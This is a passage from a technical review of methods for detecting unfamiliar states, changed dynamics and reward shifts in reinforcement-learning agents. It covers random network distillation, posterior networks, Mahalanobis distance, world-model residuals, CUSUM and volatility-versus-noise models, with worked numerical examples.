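Random network distillation, the exploration method that Burda and colleagues introduced, can provide a familiarity score without estimating a density. A target network f, whose random weights never change, turns each observation x into a list of numbers. A predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce these numbers on the training data. The score is the squared distance between the two outputs:

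score(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

In a familiar state, the target might output (0.4, −1.2) and the predictor (0.5, −1.0), for a score of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. In an unfamiliar state, the target might output (−0.6, 1.1) and the predictor (0.9, 0.3), for a score of 2.25 + 0.64 = 2.89. The target's output depends only on the current observation, so random rewards and random transitions don't make it harder to predict. The score has no units, so 0.05 is low only compared with the scores of other normal states.

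A predictor that copied the target perfectly everywhere would give every state a score of zero. Burda and colleagues raised this objection and tested it with handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of pictures constant. The error on new pictures of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training data grew, so the predictor had not learned to copy the target for every picture.

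They also relate the score to an ensemble with random prior functions. Each output acts roughly like one ensemble member that has learned to predict zero, and the score resembles the variance among the members. Because the correct answer is always zero, this variance does not grow with the agent's value estimates, which is an advantage over comparing the estimates themselves.

The target network cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs, so Burda and colleagues subtract a running mean from each input, divide by a running standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5. In a detector, the designer should freeze the mean and standard deviation after training, because running averages would gradually absorb a slow drift. Clipping also makes a reading 6 standard deviations from the mean look the same as one 600 away, so a separate check on each sensor's raw range is useful.

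*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies the method to robots with cameras, using compressed representations of the observations instead of raw images. Its predictor has two more layers than its target, so it has enough capacity to learn the familiar cases well.

### Posterior networks and the count of evidence

None of these scores estimates noise. A posterior network estimates both noise and unfamiliarity by treating density as an amount of evidence. Charpentier and colleagues built one into a Q-learning agent, where it works in four steps:

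1. An encoder network compresses the state s into a short list of features z.
2. For each action, a normalizing flow estimates the density of z. A normalizing flow is a network that reshapes a simple distribution to fit the data and can compute the density at any point. Multiplying the density by a constant gives the evidence n(s, a).
3. A decoder for each action outputs parameters χ(s, a), which describe the mean and spread of the value.
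4. The network averages these parameters with a fixed prior, which is its assumption in the absence of data. The weights are the amounts of evidence.

In symbols, with n₀ and χ₀ for the prior,

χ_post = (n₀χ₀ + nχ) / (n₀ + n)  and  n_post = n₀ + n

Charpentier and colleagues suggest a prior with n₀ = 1 and χ₀ = (0, 100). If the two parameters are the mean and the mean square, this prior has a mean of 0, a variance of 100, and the weight of one observation. In the table, the decoder always outputs the correct mean (10) and variance (25) for case A, and only the evidence differs.

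| Evidence n | Final mean | Final noise variance | Total evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 87.5 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 100.2 | 1.01 |

The noise estimate is close to the truth when there is plenty of evidence. When there is almost none, the network falls back on the prior, so the variance of 100 is assumed rather than measured. That is still safer than an ordinary variance network, whose output in an unfamiliar state can be almost anything. A detector should use the noise variance only if the evidence is high.

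The evidence depends on the chosen constant and on how well the flow fits the data, so it is not a literal count of visits. For their final scores, Charpentier and colleagues measure aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted value distribution, and epistemic uncertainty by the entropy of the distribution over that distribution's possible means and variances.

### Deep kernel learning

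Deep kernel learning also starts with an encoder, but then predicts values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that relies on similarity to known points. The model learns a set of reference points in the encoder's feature space. A function called a kernel, κ, measures the similarity between the new state's features and each reference point. The variance of the prediction is

σ² = c − kᵀCk

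where c is the variance in the absence of data, k lists the similarities, and C is a matrix that depends on the reference points. With c = 1 and one reference point whose value is known exactly, this becomes 1 − κ². For a common kernel, κ = exp(−distance²/2), the variance is 0 at the reference point, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. Far from all reference points it returns to c, so an unfamiliar state gets a high variance.

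The model outputs only one mean and one variance for each action. Charpentier and colleagues treat the whole variance as epistemic and acknowledge that the method does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A standard Gaussian process can include a noise term, but that term has the same size in every state, so the process cannot represent an environment where case A is noisy and other states are quiet.

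### Results on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander

Charpentier and colleagues tested posterior networks and deep kernel learning by replacing the observations with random numbers, the test in which ensembles did poorly. They trained each agent with five random seeds, saved 20 versions during training, and compared epistemic uncertainty over ten normal episodes and ten random ones. On CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, both models reached a very high AUROC in most settings. The paper gives no single number for each task because it reports the results as curves.

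Only the posterior network's epistemic uncertainty fell as the agent gained experience, as an estimate of missing knowledge should. The uncertainty from deep kernel learning rose or did not settle, so it is a poor guide to whether the agent has trained enough.

Results varied more under milder disturbances. Both models consistently became more uncertain when random factors rescaled the observations. Disturbed actions were the hardest case, and the theory gives no guarantee for them. In videos of LunarLander with strongly disturbed observations, the posterior network's uncertainty rose most as the craft approached the ground before crashing.

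Random observations are an easy test, at least on CartPole, because an episode there ends when the pole tilts more than 15 degrees (0.26 radians), and a random number with a standard deviation of 1 is beyond that limit 79% of the time. Charpentier and colleagues prove that as almost any state is scaled up without limit, the posterior network's evidence approaches zero and the variance from deep kernel learning approaches c. This guarantee does not cover a new state with ordinary-sized readings, such as an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar objects.

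### Distances inside the policy network

*A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies Mahalanobis distance to the features that the agent's policy network computes. The method, MDX, fits a separate normal distribution to the features for each action. This suits an agent that brakes in some situations and accelerates in others, because a single distribution would also cover the gap between the two groups of features.

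If the features are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which can be used to set a threshold. With two features, 95% of familiar states fall below 6.0, and with 50 features, 95% fall below 67.5. Real features may not be normally distributed, so the threshold should be checked on held-out data.

The framework also has a robust version, which protects the estimated mean and covariance from outliers in the training data. For example, 99 readings with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, plus a single faulty reading of 50, have a combined variance of about 26. A new reading of 10 then has a squared distance of 3.5, compared with 100 without the faulty reading. Robust estimates avoid this by relying on the most tightly grouped part of the data.

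An earlier version, *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), tested the approach on Atari games with three kinds of abnormal state: images with random noise, images with small adversarial changes designed to mislead the network, and out-of-distribution images. The researchers concluded that the method was effective. The 2024 version adds tests on classic control tasks and simulated driving.

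### Irrelevant noise and collapsed features

Scores that use every sensor reading respond to changes that don't matter for the task. If a television showing static appears in a warehouse after training, the score may stay high while the screen is in view.

Static present during training causes the opposite problem by raising the threshold. Suppose one important feature is 4 standard deviations from its mean. Its squared distance of 16 is far above the 95% threshold of 3.8 for one feature. Adding 99 irrelevant noisy features raises the threshold to 124, but the abnormal state's squared distance averages only 115, so the detector misses it about three times in four.

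Learned features can remove irrelevant noise, since representing the television does little to help a policy network choose actions. But they may also remove important information. If the policy needed only the distance to the nearest obstacle, a child and a crate two metres away could produce nearly identical features. No density estimate over those features, however accurate, could then tell the child from the crate.

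One remedy is to learn the features from the observations instead of from the choice of action. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) does this for a physical system and uses the distance to decide when to switch from the learned policy to another controller. Such features keep more detail, but some of it may be noise. A designer who cannot tell in advance which details matter can compute one score from the policy's features and another from the observations, then test both on states held out from training.

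### Familiar states with new outcomes

A familiar state still scores as familiar when its rewards or dynamics change. When Mittag and colleagues changed only the recorded rewards, the scores of all their detectors, including Mahalanobis distance and kernel density, stayed identical to the last digit. A comparison detector that used the rewards had an AUROC of 0.51 for the weakest change and 0.96 for the strongest.

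Changed dynamics are easier to detect, because the designer can measure the density of whole transitions instead of states. The two features in the wheel example could be the commanded speed and the speed the robot reached. A fast command followed by slow movement would then be the point (1.5, −1.5), with a squared distance of 45, even though both speeds are common. But transitions have more features than states, so their density is harder to estimate.

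A state score remains useful alongside a detector that checks transitions. Prashant and colleagues point out that methods for detecting changed transitions cannot identify unfamiliar states as the cause of a problem. For example, a robot may enter a new hall where every movement is predictable but its value estimates are badly wrong. Mittag and colleagues found no improvement from adding a density score for states and actions to a transition-based detector, but that comparison covered only four disturbances: sensor noise, missing readings, a sudden jump in the observations and a stuck actuator. All four can also disturb transitions, and none put the agent in an unfamiliar state with normal physics, where the density score should help most.

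Adding the reward to the features would let the density score detect reward changes, but it would also bring reward noise back into the score. In case A, an ordinary reward of 0 is 2 standard deviations from the mean and would add 4 to the squared distance if the reward were independent of the other features. The alarm is easier to interpret if the reward is kept out of the density score and checked with the standardised error instead.

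## Checking whether the environment's rules have changed

A warehouse robot drives down an aisle it has crossed thousands of times. In training, the command "forward" moved it about 1 metre per step, but a worn motor now moves it only 0.7 metres. Because the aisle is familiar, neither a density score nor ensemble disagreement reveals the change. Neither would reveal a halved reward if the robot moved normally.

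A dynamics model reveals the worn motor immediately, because it predicts a move of 1 metre and the robot moves only 0.7 metres. A reward model, which predicts the reward, can reveal the second change, but this usually takes more than one step.

### Separate predictions for the next state and the reward

Such a prediction error is also called a residual. A detector should record the transition and reward residuals separately, and the designer has to decide which next state to give the reward model.

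Suppose the robot earns 10 points per metre, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and receives 7 points after moving 0.7 metres. If the reward model uses the predicted next state, in which the robot has moved 1 metre, the expected reward is 10 points and the reward residual is −3, even though the reward rule hasn't changed. If the model uses the actual next state, the expected reward is 7 points and the residual is zero, so the motor fault doesn't affect it. Agents that plan ahead generally use the predicted next state, because they need rewards for moves they have not yet made.

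In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) credit da Silva and colleagues (2006) with first using errors in predicting states and rewards to recognise a changed environment. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) put state and reward prediction in separate modules and tested the agent with new dynamics, new rewards, and both together.

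The residuals also need separate baselines, because the two models may learn at different speeds. In a synthetic control task, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) found that ten times as much data cut the reward model's error by about 89% and the dynamics model's by only about 22%. The task used random neural networks for both its physics and its rewards, so the ratio may not carry over to real robots.

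### Scoring the closest of many predictions

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) of Haider and colleagues allows for randomness in the environment by comparing the outcome with many predictions and keeping only the closest. It works in five steps:

1. Run the trained agent under normal conditions and record its states, actions and next states.
2. Train five networks, each on a different random sample of the recording. For every feature of the next state, each network outputs a mean and a variance, which it learns with the Gaussian loss.
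3. At each new step, draw 200 possible next states from each network's predicted distribution, for a total of 1,000.
4. Compute the squared error of each sample and keep the smallest as the score.
5. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, such as the highest score on held-out normal data.

In the notation of Mittag and colleagues, the score is

score = min over m, k of ‖s′ − ŝ′₍ₘ,ₖ₎‖²

where m is the network and k is the sample.

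Suppose the robot's networks all predict that it will move 1 metre, with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres on a dry floor and 0.2 metres on a wet one. The robot then moves 0.7 metres.

| Floor | Distance from the mean | Smallest squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 standard deviations | About 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Wet | 1.5 standard deviations | Almost 0 | 0.13 |

On the dry floor, the lowest of 1,000 samples is typically about 0.84, so none comes close to 0.7. On the wet floor, some sample almost certainly lands within a few millimetres of 0.7. The smallest error is therefore larger on the dry floor, where the move is abnormal. The average error, which includes the spread of the predictions, is instead larger on the wet floor, where the move is ordinary. Ensemble disagreement is zero in both rows.

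Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on four simulated control tasks, using only 50 normal episodes for training and validation. Each severe change to the masses, actions or forces began at a random time and lasted until the end of the episode. The table gives the AUROC for individual steps.

| Score | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM, smallest error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
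| Variance of the same samples | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Distance to similar recorded transitions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recurrent quantile detector | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The method in the third row doesn't use a dynamics model. It looks up the most similar combinations of state, action and next state in the recording, and it did as well as PEDM on HalfCheetah. So much of the benefit may come from including the action and its outcome, regardless of the model used.

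PEDM's smallest error separated normal from disturbed steps better than the average, median or largest error. It also matched or beat the probability of the outcome under the predicted distributions. That probability scored 0.84 on HalfCheetah. In a state with many features, it can be extremely low even for a normal step, so tiny errors distort it.

Using the smallest error can hide an abnormal outcome when there are many samples. A normal distribution gives every outcome some probability, so with enough samples, one would land near any outcome. Haider and colleagues did not see this happen with 200 samples per network, but a designer who changes the number of samples should set the threshold again.

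PEDM was weakest against slow changes. When a sensor reading drifted gradually, the AUROC was 0.57 on CartPole and 0.65 on HalfCheetah, compared with at least 0.89 for the other sensor faults on those tasks. Haider and colleagues regard the drift as minor because it hardly affected the agents' rewards. It is also hard to detect from a single step, because consecutive readings are wrong by almost the same amount and the change between them looks right. PEDM also cannot detect a changed reward, because it predicts only the next state.

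### An earlier detector with memory

The recurrent quantile detector in the table comes from Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*. Its networks predict quantiles of each feature instead of a mean and a variance, so they can represent noise of any shape. They also have a memory of earlier observations, which raised the AUROC on Acrobot from 0.78 to 0.89. The detector's score is the average absolute difference between the actual observation and 40 samples, eight from each of five networks. Unlike PEDM, the networks do not receive the agent's action.

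Danesh and Fern tested the detector on seven simulated tasks. Its AUROC for sensor faults was at least 0.98 on six of the tasks. For changed dynamics, such as wind, stronger gravity or weaker motors, it was between 0.78 and 0.87, even though these changes generally reduced the agents' reward more than sensor faults did. The alarm fired on 7% to 17% of normal steps, a rate they considered too high for practical use.

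The detector did worse in later tests. PEDM clearly outperformed it in Haider and colleagues' comparison, but they could not reproduce the detector's original scores, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, tuned the detector's settings for each task and still found false-alarm rates of 17% to 43% in four undisturbed Atari games.

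### Random transitions

PEDM handles the wet floor well because the robot's movements there follow a normal distribution. Suppose instead that a loose tile makes the robot either move 1 metre or stay still, with equal probability. A perfect model would put half its samples at 0 and half at 1. The smallest error would then be zero for both ordinary outcomes and 0.25 for a move of half a metre, which never happened in training. The average error would rank them the wrong way round, with 0.5 for the ordinary outcomes and 0.25 for the impossible one.

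PEDM's networks cannot represent two separate outcomes. The best-fitting normal distribution has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so 1,000 samples cover the whole range and all three outcomes score almost zero. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Edinburgh master's thesis (Chobanov, 2023), criticises PEDM for assuming normally distributed outcomes and the recurrent detector for averaging over samples.

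Chobanov's alternative takes a short window of steps, hides some of the observations and has a network fill them in. The visible observations show which of several random outcomes occurred, so the network doesn't have to predict it. He tested the method in a 10 × 10 grid where each move went in the opposite direction with probability p, and the rule change rotated every action by 90 degrees. The detector recognised 99% of normal windows. Its F1 score for abnormal windows was about 0.98 at p = 0.1 but only 0.36 at p = 0.4, where the agent often went back and forth around the same spot with or without the change.

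Chobanov acknowledges that the method cannot detect a change in the probabilities alone. If the wind on the cliff path strengthened, for example, falls would become more common, but no single fall would prove that anything had changed, because falls were already possible. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) avoids the problem by dating a change to the first observation that was impossible under the old rules, so the stronger wind would never count as a change.

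Even large models can fail to learn how random their environment is. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, modified the game Bank Heist so that the player's car jumped to another city with a probability of 0.001 per step. They then repeated one action for 1,000 steps in both the original and modified games. The variance of the actual states was about 300 higher in the modified game, but the variance predicted by two learned models was at most 0.012 higher. A detector built on either model would probably mistake one of these random jumps for a change in the rules. However, the measurement depends heavily on chance, because a run of 1,000 steps contains only one jump on average.

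### Two residuals from a DreamerV3 world model

One of the two models in that test was DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy largely on experience simulated with it. DreamerV3's world model is a dynamics model that also predicts rewards. Designers often discard the world model after training, but in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) keep it running as a detector.

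At every step, the model predicts the next 15 observations and rewards. Once those steps have passed, the software computes a residual for each state variable x:

e(x) = (1/15) Σᵢ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|

The observation residual is the average of e(x) over all the variables, and it serves as a transition residual. The same formula applied to the rewards gives the reward residual. The software keeps a rolling mean and standard deviation for each residual, and detects a change when either residual is more than three standard deviations from its mean. The agent then starts learning again from new data.

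Domberg and Schildbach tried this on three robots:

- **Walker.** After 5,000 steps, they halved the gear ratio of a random joint in a simulated two-legged figure. The reward fell at once and the reward residual rose. The observation residual varied between the ten runs, because some faults hardly affected the figure's walk. Most measures were approaching their old levels within 10,000 steps.
- **ANYmal.** They limited the three motors in one hind leg of a simulated four-legged robot to a third of their former speed. The robot tripped and sometimes fell. The system detected the change quickly, and the robot walked steadily again after about 5,000 steps, or four minutes, on average over nine runs. In one failed run it never recovered.
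- **Model car.** They trained the agent in simulation and moved it to a real car at one-tenth scale. The observation residual surged immediately, and the reward dropped soon afterwards. About 40,000 steps later, the reward was back to the level in simulation.

They then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce grip. The car sometimes spun out in corners, and the reward fell by about 20%, but the averaged observation residual barely changed. The residual for one variable, angular velocity, did have a clear peak, though.

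Averaging can hide such a peak. Suppose a robot has 20 independent state variables, each with a usual residual of 0.1, and one of them rises to 1. The average rises from 0.1 to 0.145. If the average has a standard deviation of 0.02, this increase is 2.25 standard deviations, which is too small to trigger an alarm. The single variable has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so its own increase is about 10 standard deviations. Checking every variable separately would catch the change, but it would also create more chances for false alarms.

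In their earlier study, Domberg and Schildbach warned that an overall error can be too vague. Changes to the whole environment often caused small errors in many variables, while a local fault caused larger errors in a few. The size of the error also depended on what the robot was doing. A simulated arm's observation error peaked at about 1.5 during a normal ball pickup but reached only about 1.0 after an elbow fault while it was holding the ball in place, so any fixed threshold low enough to flag the fault would also have flagged the normal pickup.

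The three-standard-deviation rule looks too loose for a fast robot. If the residuals were normally distributed, each would cross its limit about once in 370 steps, which is once every 18 seconds on average for the car, running at 20 steps per second. The results are mainly curves of rewards and residuals, without false-alarm rates, and they show more about how well the robots recovered than how reliable the alarm was. A method that accumulates evidence can be stricter. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) applied one to DreamerV3's dynamics loss and detected doubled gravity within 200 to 1,000 frames in three runs, without an earlier false alarm.

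Domberg and Schildbach did not test any robot under a changed reward rule, and they leave this to future work. Their reward residual would be hard to interpret then, because the model predicts each reward from an imagined state. The residual rises when the robot moves differently, even if the reward rule is the same.

### The four combinations of residuals

On a dry floor, the robot in the aisle should move 1 metre, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and earn 10 points per metre, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The reward model uses the actual next state. The table shows one step for each combination, with each residual divided by its standard deviation.

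| Move | Reward | Transition residual | Reward residual | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 m | 10.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | No detectable change |
| 1.02 m | 8.2 | +0.4 | **−4** | Reward noise, a new reward rule or a faulty reward sensor |
| 0.70 m | 7.1 | **−6** | +0.2 | Changed dynamics or a rare random movement |
| 0.70 m | 5.0 | **−6** | **−4** | Changes in both rules, an unfamiliar state or a faulty position sensor |

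**When both are low**, the step fits the old rules, but the agent may still perform poorly. Most individual steps can look normal after a change in probabilities or in an unfamiliar hall with the same physics.

Only the transition residual is high here, because the robot moved less than predicted but received the right reward for the distance it moved. If the reward model had used the predicted move rather than the actual one, it would have predicted 10 points, and both residuals would have been high.

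A high transition residual can also come from missing experience. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent that always passed through a door from left to right, so it had no reason to look at the back of the door. When they started it on the other side, their detector flagged the view of the back as new, although it had been possible all along. The detector's accuracy in this test was 0.49, compared with 0.91 when the agent had trained from both sides. A density score would help here, because the view was rare in training.

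When both residuals are high, their signs can help separate the explanations. Suppose the robot moved 1 metre but a faulty position sensor reported 0.7. The robot would earn about 10 points where the reward model predicted 7, so the reward residual would be +6 instead of −4.

A high reward residual with a low transition residual is the hardest combination to interpret, because it could come from reward noise or a new reward rule. Both leave the transitions unchanged, and the state is familiar in both cases, so neither the transition residual nor a density score can tell them apart.

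In Case A, a single reward is weak evidence that the rules have changed. The reward has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and the agent receives 0. If a new rule had lowered the mean to 5, a reward near 0 would be about 4.5 times as likely as under the old rule. But if the chance of such a change was 1 in 1,000 before this step, it is only about 1 in 220 afterwards. A more extreme reward would be stronger evidence, unless the noise has heavy tails. The agent needs either more rewards from similar situations or an independent check of the reward.

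Combining the two residuals into a single score would discard these distinctions. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) makes a similar point about robots that check a planned movement before carrying it out. A merged score does not show whether the plan contradicts the dynamics model or merely differs from recorded behaviour. Merging also did not improve detection on a simulated pushing task, where the plain transition error had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.957 for the maximum of several signals. A detector can still use one alarm for both residuals if it logs them separately.

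## Accumulating evidence over time

A single reward of 0 in case A is weak evidence that the mean has dropped from 10 to 5. Twenty rewards that average 5 are strong evidence, because they are about 22,000 times as likely with a mean of 5 as with a mean of 10. Even if the chance of such a change was 1 in 1,000 beforehand, these twenty rewards raise the odds to about 22 to 1 in its favour.

Independent noise tends to cancel when the agent averages many errors, but a lasting shift in the mean adds the same amount to every error. The average of n independent errors has a standard error of σ/√n, so a shift of Δ equals three standard errors when

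n = (3σ / Δ)²

With σ = 5, a shift of 1 equals three standard errors after 15² = 225 steps, and a shift of 5 does after only 9. For the smaller shift, noise still keeps the observed average below three standard errors half the time at 225 steps. The detector needs about 460 steps to exceed that threshold 90% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the start of the shift is known. If a robot runs normally for 10,000 steps and its mean reward then drops by 1, the average over the whole period has fallen by only 0.02 after another 225 steps. Averaging over a recent window avoids this dilution, but a long window reacts slowly to large shifts and a short one misses small shifts.

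### The CUSUM rule

The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, needs neither a starting time nor a window. It keeps a running total g:

g = max(0, previous g + error − reference mean − slack)

The reference mean is the average error on normal data. The slack is a fixed amount that makes g fall on average when there is only noise, and the detector raises an alarm when g passes a threshold. Because g cannot go below zero, a long normal period does not build up credit that would delay a later alarm. This version catches increases. For decreases, the detector runs a second sum with the sign of the deviation reversed:

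g = max(0, previous g − error + reference mean − slack)

The statistics program JMP sets the slack to half the shift that the user wants to detect. This choice follows from the likelihood ratio of the new mean to the old one. If the noise is normal with variance σ², the shift has size Δ, and d is the deviation from the old mean in the direction of the shift, each step adds (Δ/σ²)(d − Δ/2) to the log of the ratio. CUSUM adds up the d − Δ/2 terms and resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative, which happens when the data since the last reset are more likely under the old mean.

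The table shows the sum for decreases on ten made-up errors, with a reference mean of 0, a slack of 2.5 and a threshold of 25. The shifted errors are the same ten errors with 5 subtracted from each.

| Step | Error, noise alone | g | Error, mean 5 lower | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −6 | 3.5 | −11 | 8.5 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | −4 | 10 |
| 4 | +7 | 0 | +2 | 5.5 |
| 5 | −3 | 0.5 | −8 | 11 |
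| 6 | −8 | 6 | −13 | 21.5 |
| 7 | +2 | 1.5 | −3 | 22 |
| 8 | −1 | 0 | −6 | **25.5** |
| 9 | +5 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| 10 | −4 | 1.5 | −9 | 29.5 |

The alarm comes at step 8, although no single error reaches three standard deviations. With these settings and normal noise, a standard approximation gives an average delay of about 10 steps and an average of about 940 steps between false alarms. Without the slack, noise alone would trigger an alarm after about 38 steps.

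A stricter threshold delays detection, especially for small shifts. In the next table, σ is still 5, the slack is half the shift, and each threshold is set so that noise alone crosses it about once in 10,000 steps.

| Shift in the mean | Steps to three standard errors | CUSUM threshold | Average CUSUM delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 127 | 217 steps |
| 2.5 | 36 | 66 | 49 steps |
| 5 | 9 | 37 | 15 steps |

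A sum designed for a large shift can miss a small one indefinitely. With a slack of 2.5, g still falls by 1.5 per step on average after a shift of 1. A designer who doesn't know the size of the shift can run several sums at once, but this causes more false alarms. If the noise differs between states, the sums should use the standardised error z.

### When only the variance changes

If the standard deviation of the reward rises from 5 to 7.1, the variance doubles but the average error stays at zero. A sum of the errors is a poor test for this, so the detector needs a separate sum of squared deviations from the reference mean:

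g = max(0, previous g + deviation² − c)

The likelihood ratio again gives the right constant. For a variance that rises from σ₀² to σ₁²,

c = ln(σ₁²/σ₀²) / (1/σ₀² − 1/σ₁²)

which is 34.7 for a rise from 25 to 50. Multiplying the ten noise-only errors in the table by √2 doubles their variance. The sums for the mean then never exceed 11, but the sum of squares climbs to 145, compared with a peak of 29 for the original errors. For normal noise, a doubled variance reaches three standard errors after only 18 steps.

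A stuck reward sensor makes the squared errors too small, so detecting it requires another sum with the sign reversed. A constant of 17.3 suits a halved variance, and with that constant each error of exactly zero adds 17.3 to the sum.

A single error of 20 adds 365 to the sum of squares, so heavy-tailed noise can cause a false alarm, and designers may want to cap each contribution. Also, as in the four reward cases, a drop of 5 in the mean increases the squares as much as doubling the variance does, so the sum can't distinguish the two. Using half the squared difference between successive errors instead solves this second problem, because a constant shift cancels out, but it works only if successive errors are independent.

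### Rewards that vary and correlate within an episode

If value estimates were exact and the agent saw the full state, successive TD errors would be uncorrelated. In practice, value estimates are too high in some regions of the state space and too low in others, so an agent that stays in one region produces a run of TD errors with the same sign. Raw rewards are usually even more correlated. For example, a robot that has stumbled earns little reward for many steps.

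Averaging is less effective when errors are correlated. If the correlation between consecutive errors is 0.8 and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the variance of a long average is nine times as large as for independent errors, so the agent needs 2,025 steps instead of 225.

In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) treat a whole episode as one observation with many parts. They assume that the agent is trained and no longer learning, and that its rewards have been recorded under normal conditions. From this recording, they estimate the mean reward at each time step and the covariance matrix Σ of the rewards at different steps. In HalfCheetah, rewards were correlated across hundreds of steps, and their variance changed throughout the episode.

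Their main test adds up the rewards with the weights

W = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹

where 1 is a list of ones. When the rewards are independent, each weight is one divided by the variance of that step. Suppose an episode has two steps whose rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and both means drop by 1. The plain sum drops by 2 but has a standard deviation of about 10, so the drop takes 227 episodes to reach three standard errors. The weighted sum takes 9, because the noisy step hardly counts.

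Greenberg and Mannor prove that this test is the best possible if rewards are normally distributed and drop by the same amount at every step. Without normality, it is still at least as powerful as the plain average when the amount of data is large. The test can also raise an alarm before an episode ends. A second version adds up the lowest weighted deviations to detect drops that affect only some steps.

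They tested frozen agents on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid after changing the penalty for using force or the physics, with 100 runs per change. To set thresholds, they resampled whole recorded episodes, which preserves the correlations within each one. When the penalty for force increased, their tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes. The plain average, CUSUM and Hotelling's test, which checks for a change in any direction, rarely detected it. In Pendulum, the plain average never detected the change, even when the penalty tripled.

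Some of the standard tests did worse with more data. In HalfCheetah, they sometimes did better with 100 steps than with ten full episodes of 1,000 steps, because the later steps were noisier and the tests gave them too much weight.

The comparison may understate how well CUSUM can perform. CUSUM's slack was half a standard deviation, which suits a drop of one standard deviation per step, so the sum could keep falling during smaller drops. The weighted test failed when lengthening Pendulum's pole reduced many rewards but slightly raised the ones with the largest weights. Running the plain average, Hotelling's test and the partial-drop test together gave reasonable results in every scenario.

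The method needs enough recorded episodes to estimate the covariances. In HalfCheetah, 300 episodes were sufficient after averaging the rewards in blocks of 25 steps. The method detects only that rewards have dropped. A larger penalty on force changes the reward rule and stronger gravity changes the transitions, but both can trigger the same alarm.

### Separating noise from a moving mean

CUSUM tests for a shift away from a fixed reference. When the mean moves continually, the agent has to decide how much of the variation comes from that movement. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* (Piray and Daw, 2021) studies this problem in people and animals. In the paper, "stochasticity" means ordinary reward noise, and "volatility" means the speed at which the true mean changes.

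In their model, the true mean x takes a random step with variance v each time, and the outcome o adds noise with variance s:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + step,  oₜ = xₜ + noise

Higher volatility and higher stochasticity both make outcomes more variable, but they call for opposite responses. If v and s are known, the best learning rate is

α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

where w is the variance of the learner's current belief about the mean. A learner should correct its estimate by more when the mean moves quickly and by less when the outcomes are noisy.

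An agent can tell volatility from stochasticity because volatility increases the correlation between successive outcomes, while stochasticity reduces it. Each change from one outcome to the next contains one step of the mean, plus the new noise, minus the old noise, so its variance is v + 2s, where v is the volatility and s is the stochasticity. Successive changes share one noise term with opposite signs, so their covariance is −s.

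| Volatility v | Stochasticity s | Variance of changes | Correlation of successive changes | Best long-run learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 | −0.29 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.43 | 0.43 |

The last two rows have the same variance, so a detector that measured only variance could not distinguish them. The correlation differs only slightly, so it would take roughly 300 outcomes for the difference to reach three standard errors.

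Piray and Daw's full model infers v and s, both of which may change. It keeps a set of candidate pairs of values (about 100 are enough), computes a prediction from each pair, and gives more weight to the pairs whose predictions fit the outcomes. In simulations with two levels of each factor, the model estimated both correctly and adjusted its learning rate in the right directions.

Removing either half of the model changed its learning rate in the wrong direction. When the researchers fixed stochasticity at a constant, the model attributed extra noise to volatility and learned faster from noisier outcomes. When they fixed volatility instead, it attributed real changes to noise and learned more slowly. A detector that estimates only one of the two factors could make the same mistakes.

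People can tell noise from change using outcomes alone, although not all do. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) had 2,532 people catch bags dropped by a hidden bird. On average, participants updated their guesses more when the bird moved more and less when the wind scattered the bags. But 349 clearly reacted to noise as if it were change, and 315 made the reverse error.

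These studies measured learning and did not test alarms. The model also assumes that the noise is independent from one step to the next, so correlated sensor errors look like a change in the mean.

### Correlated disturbances

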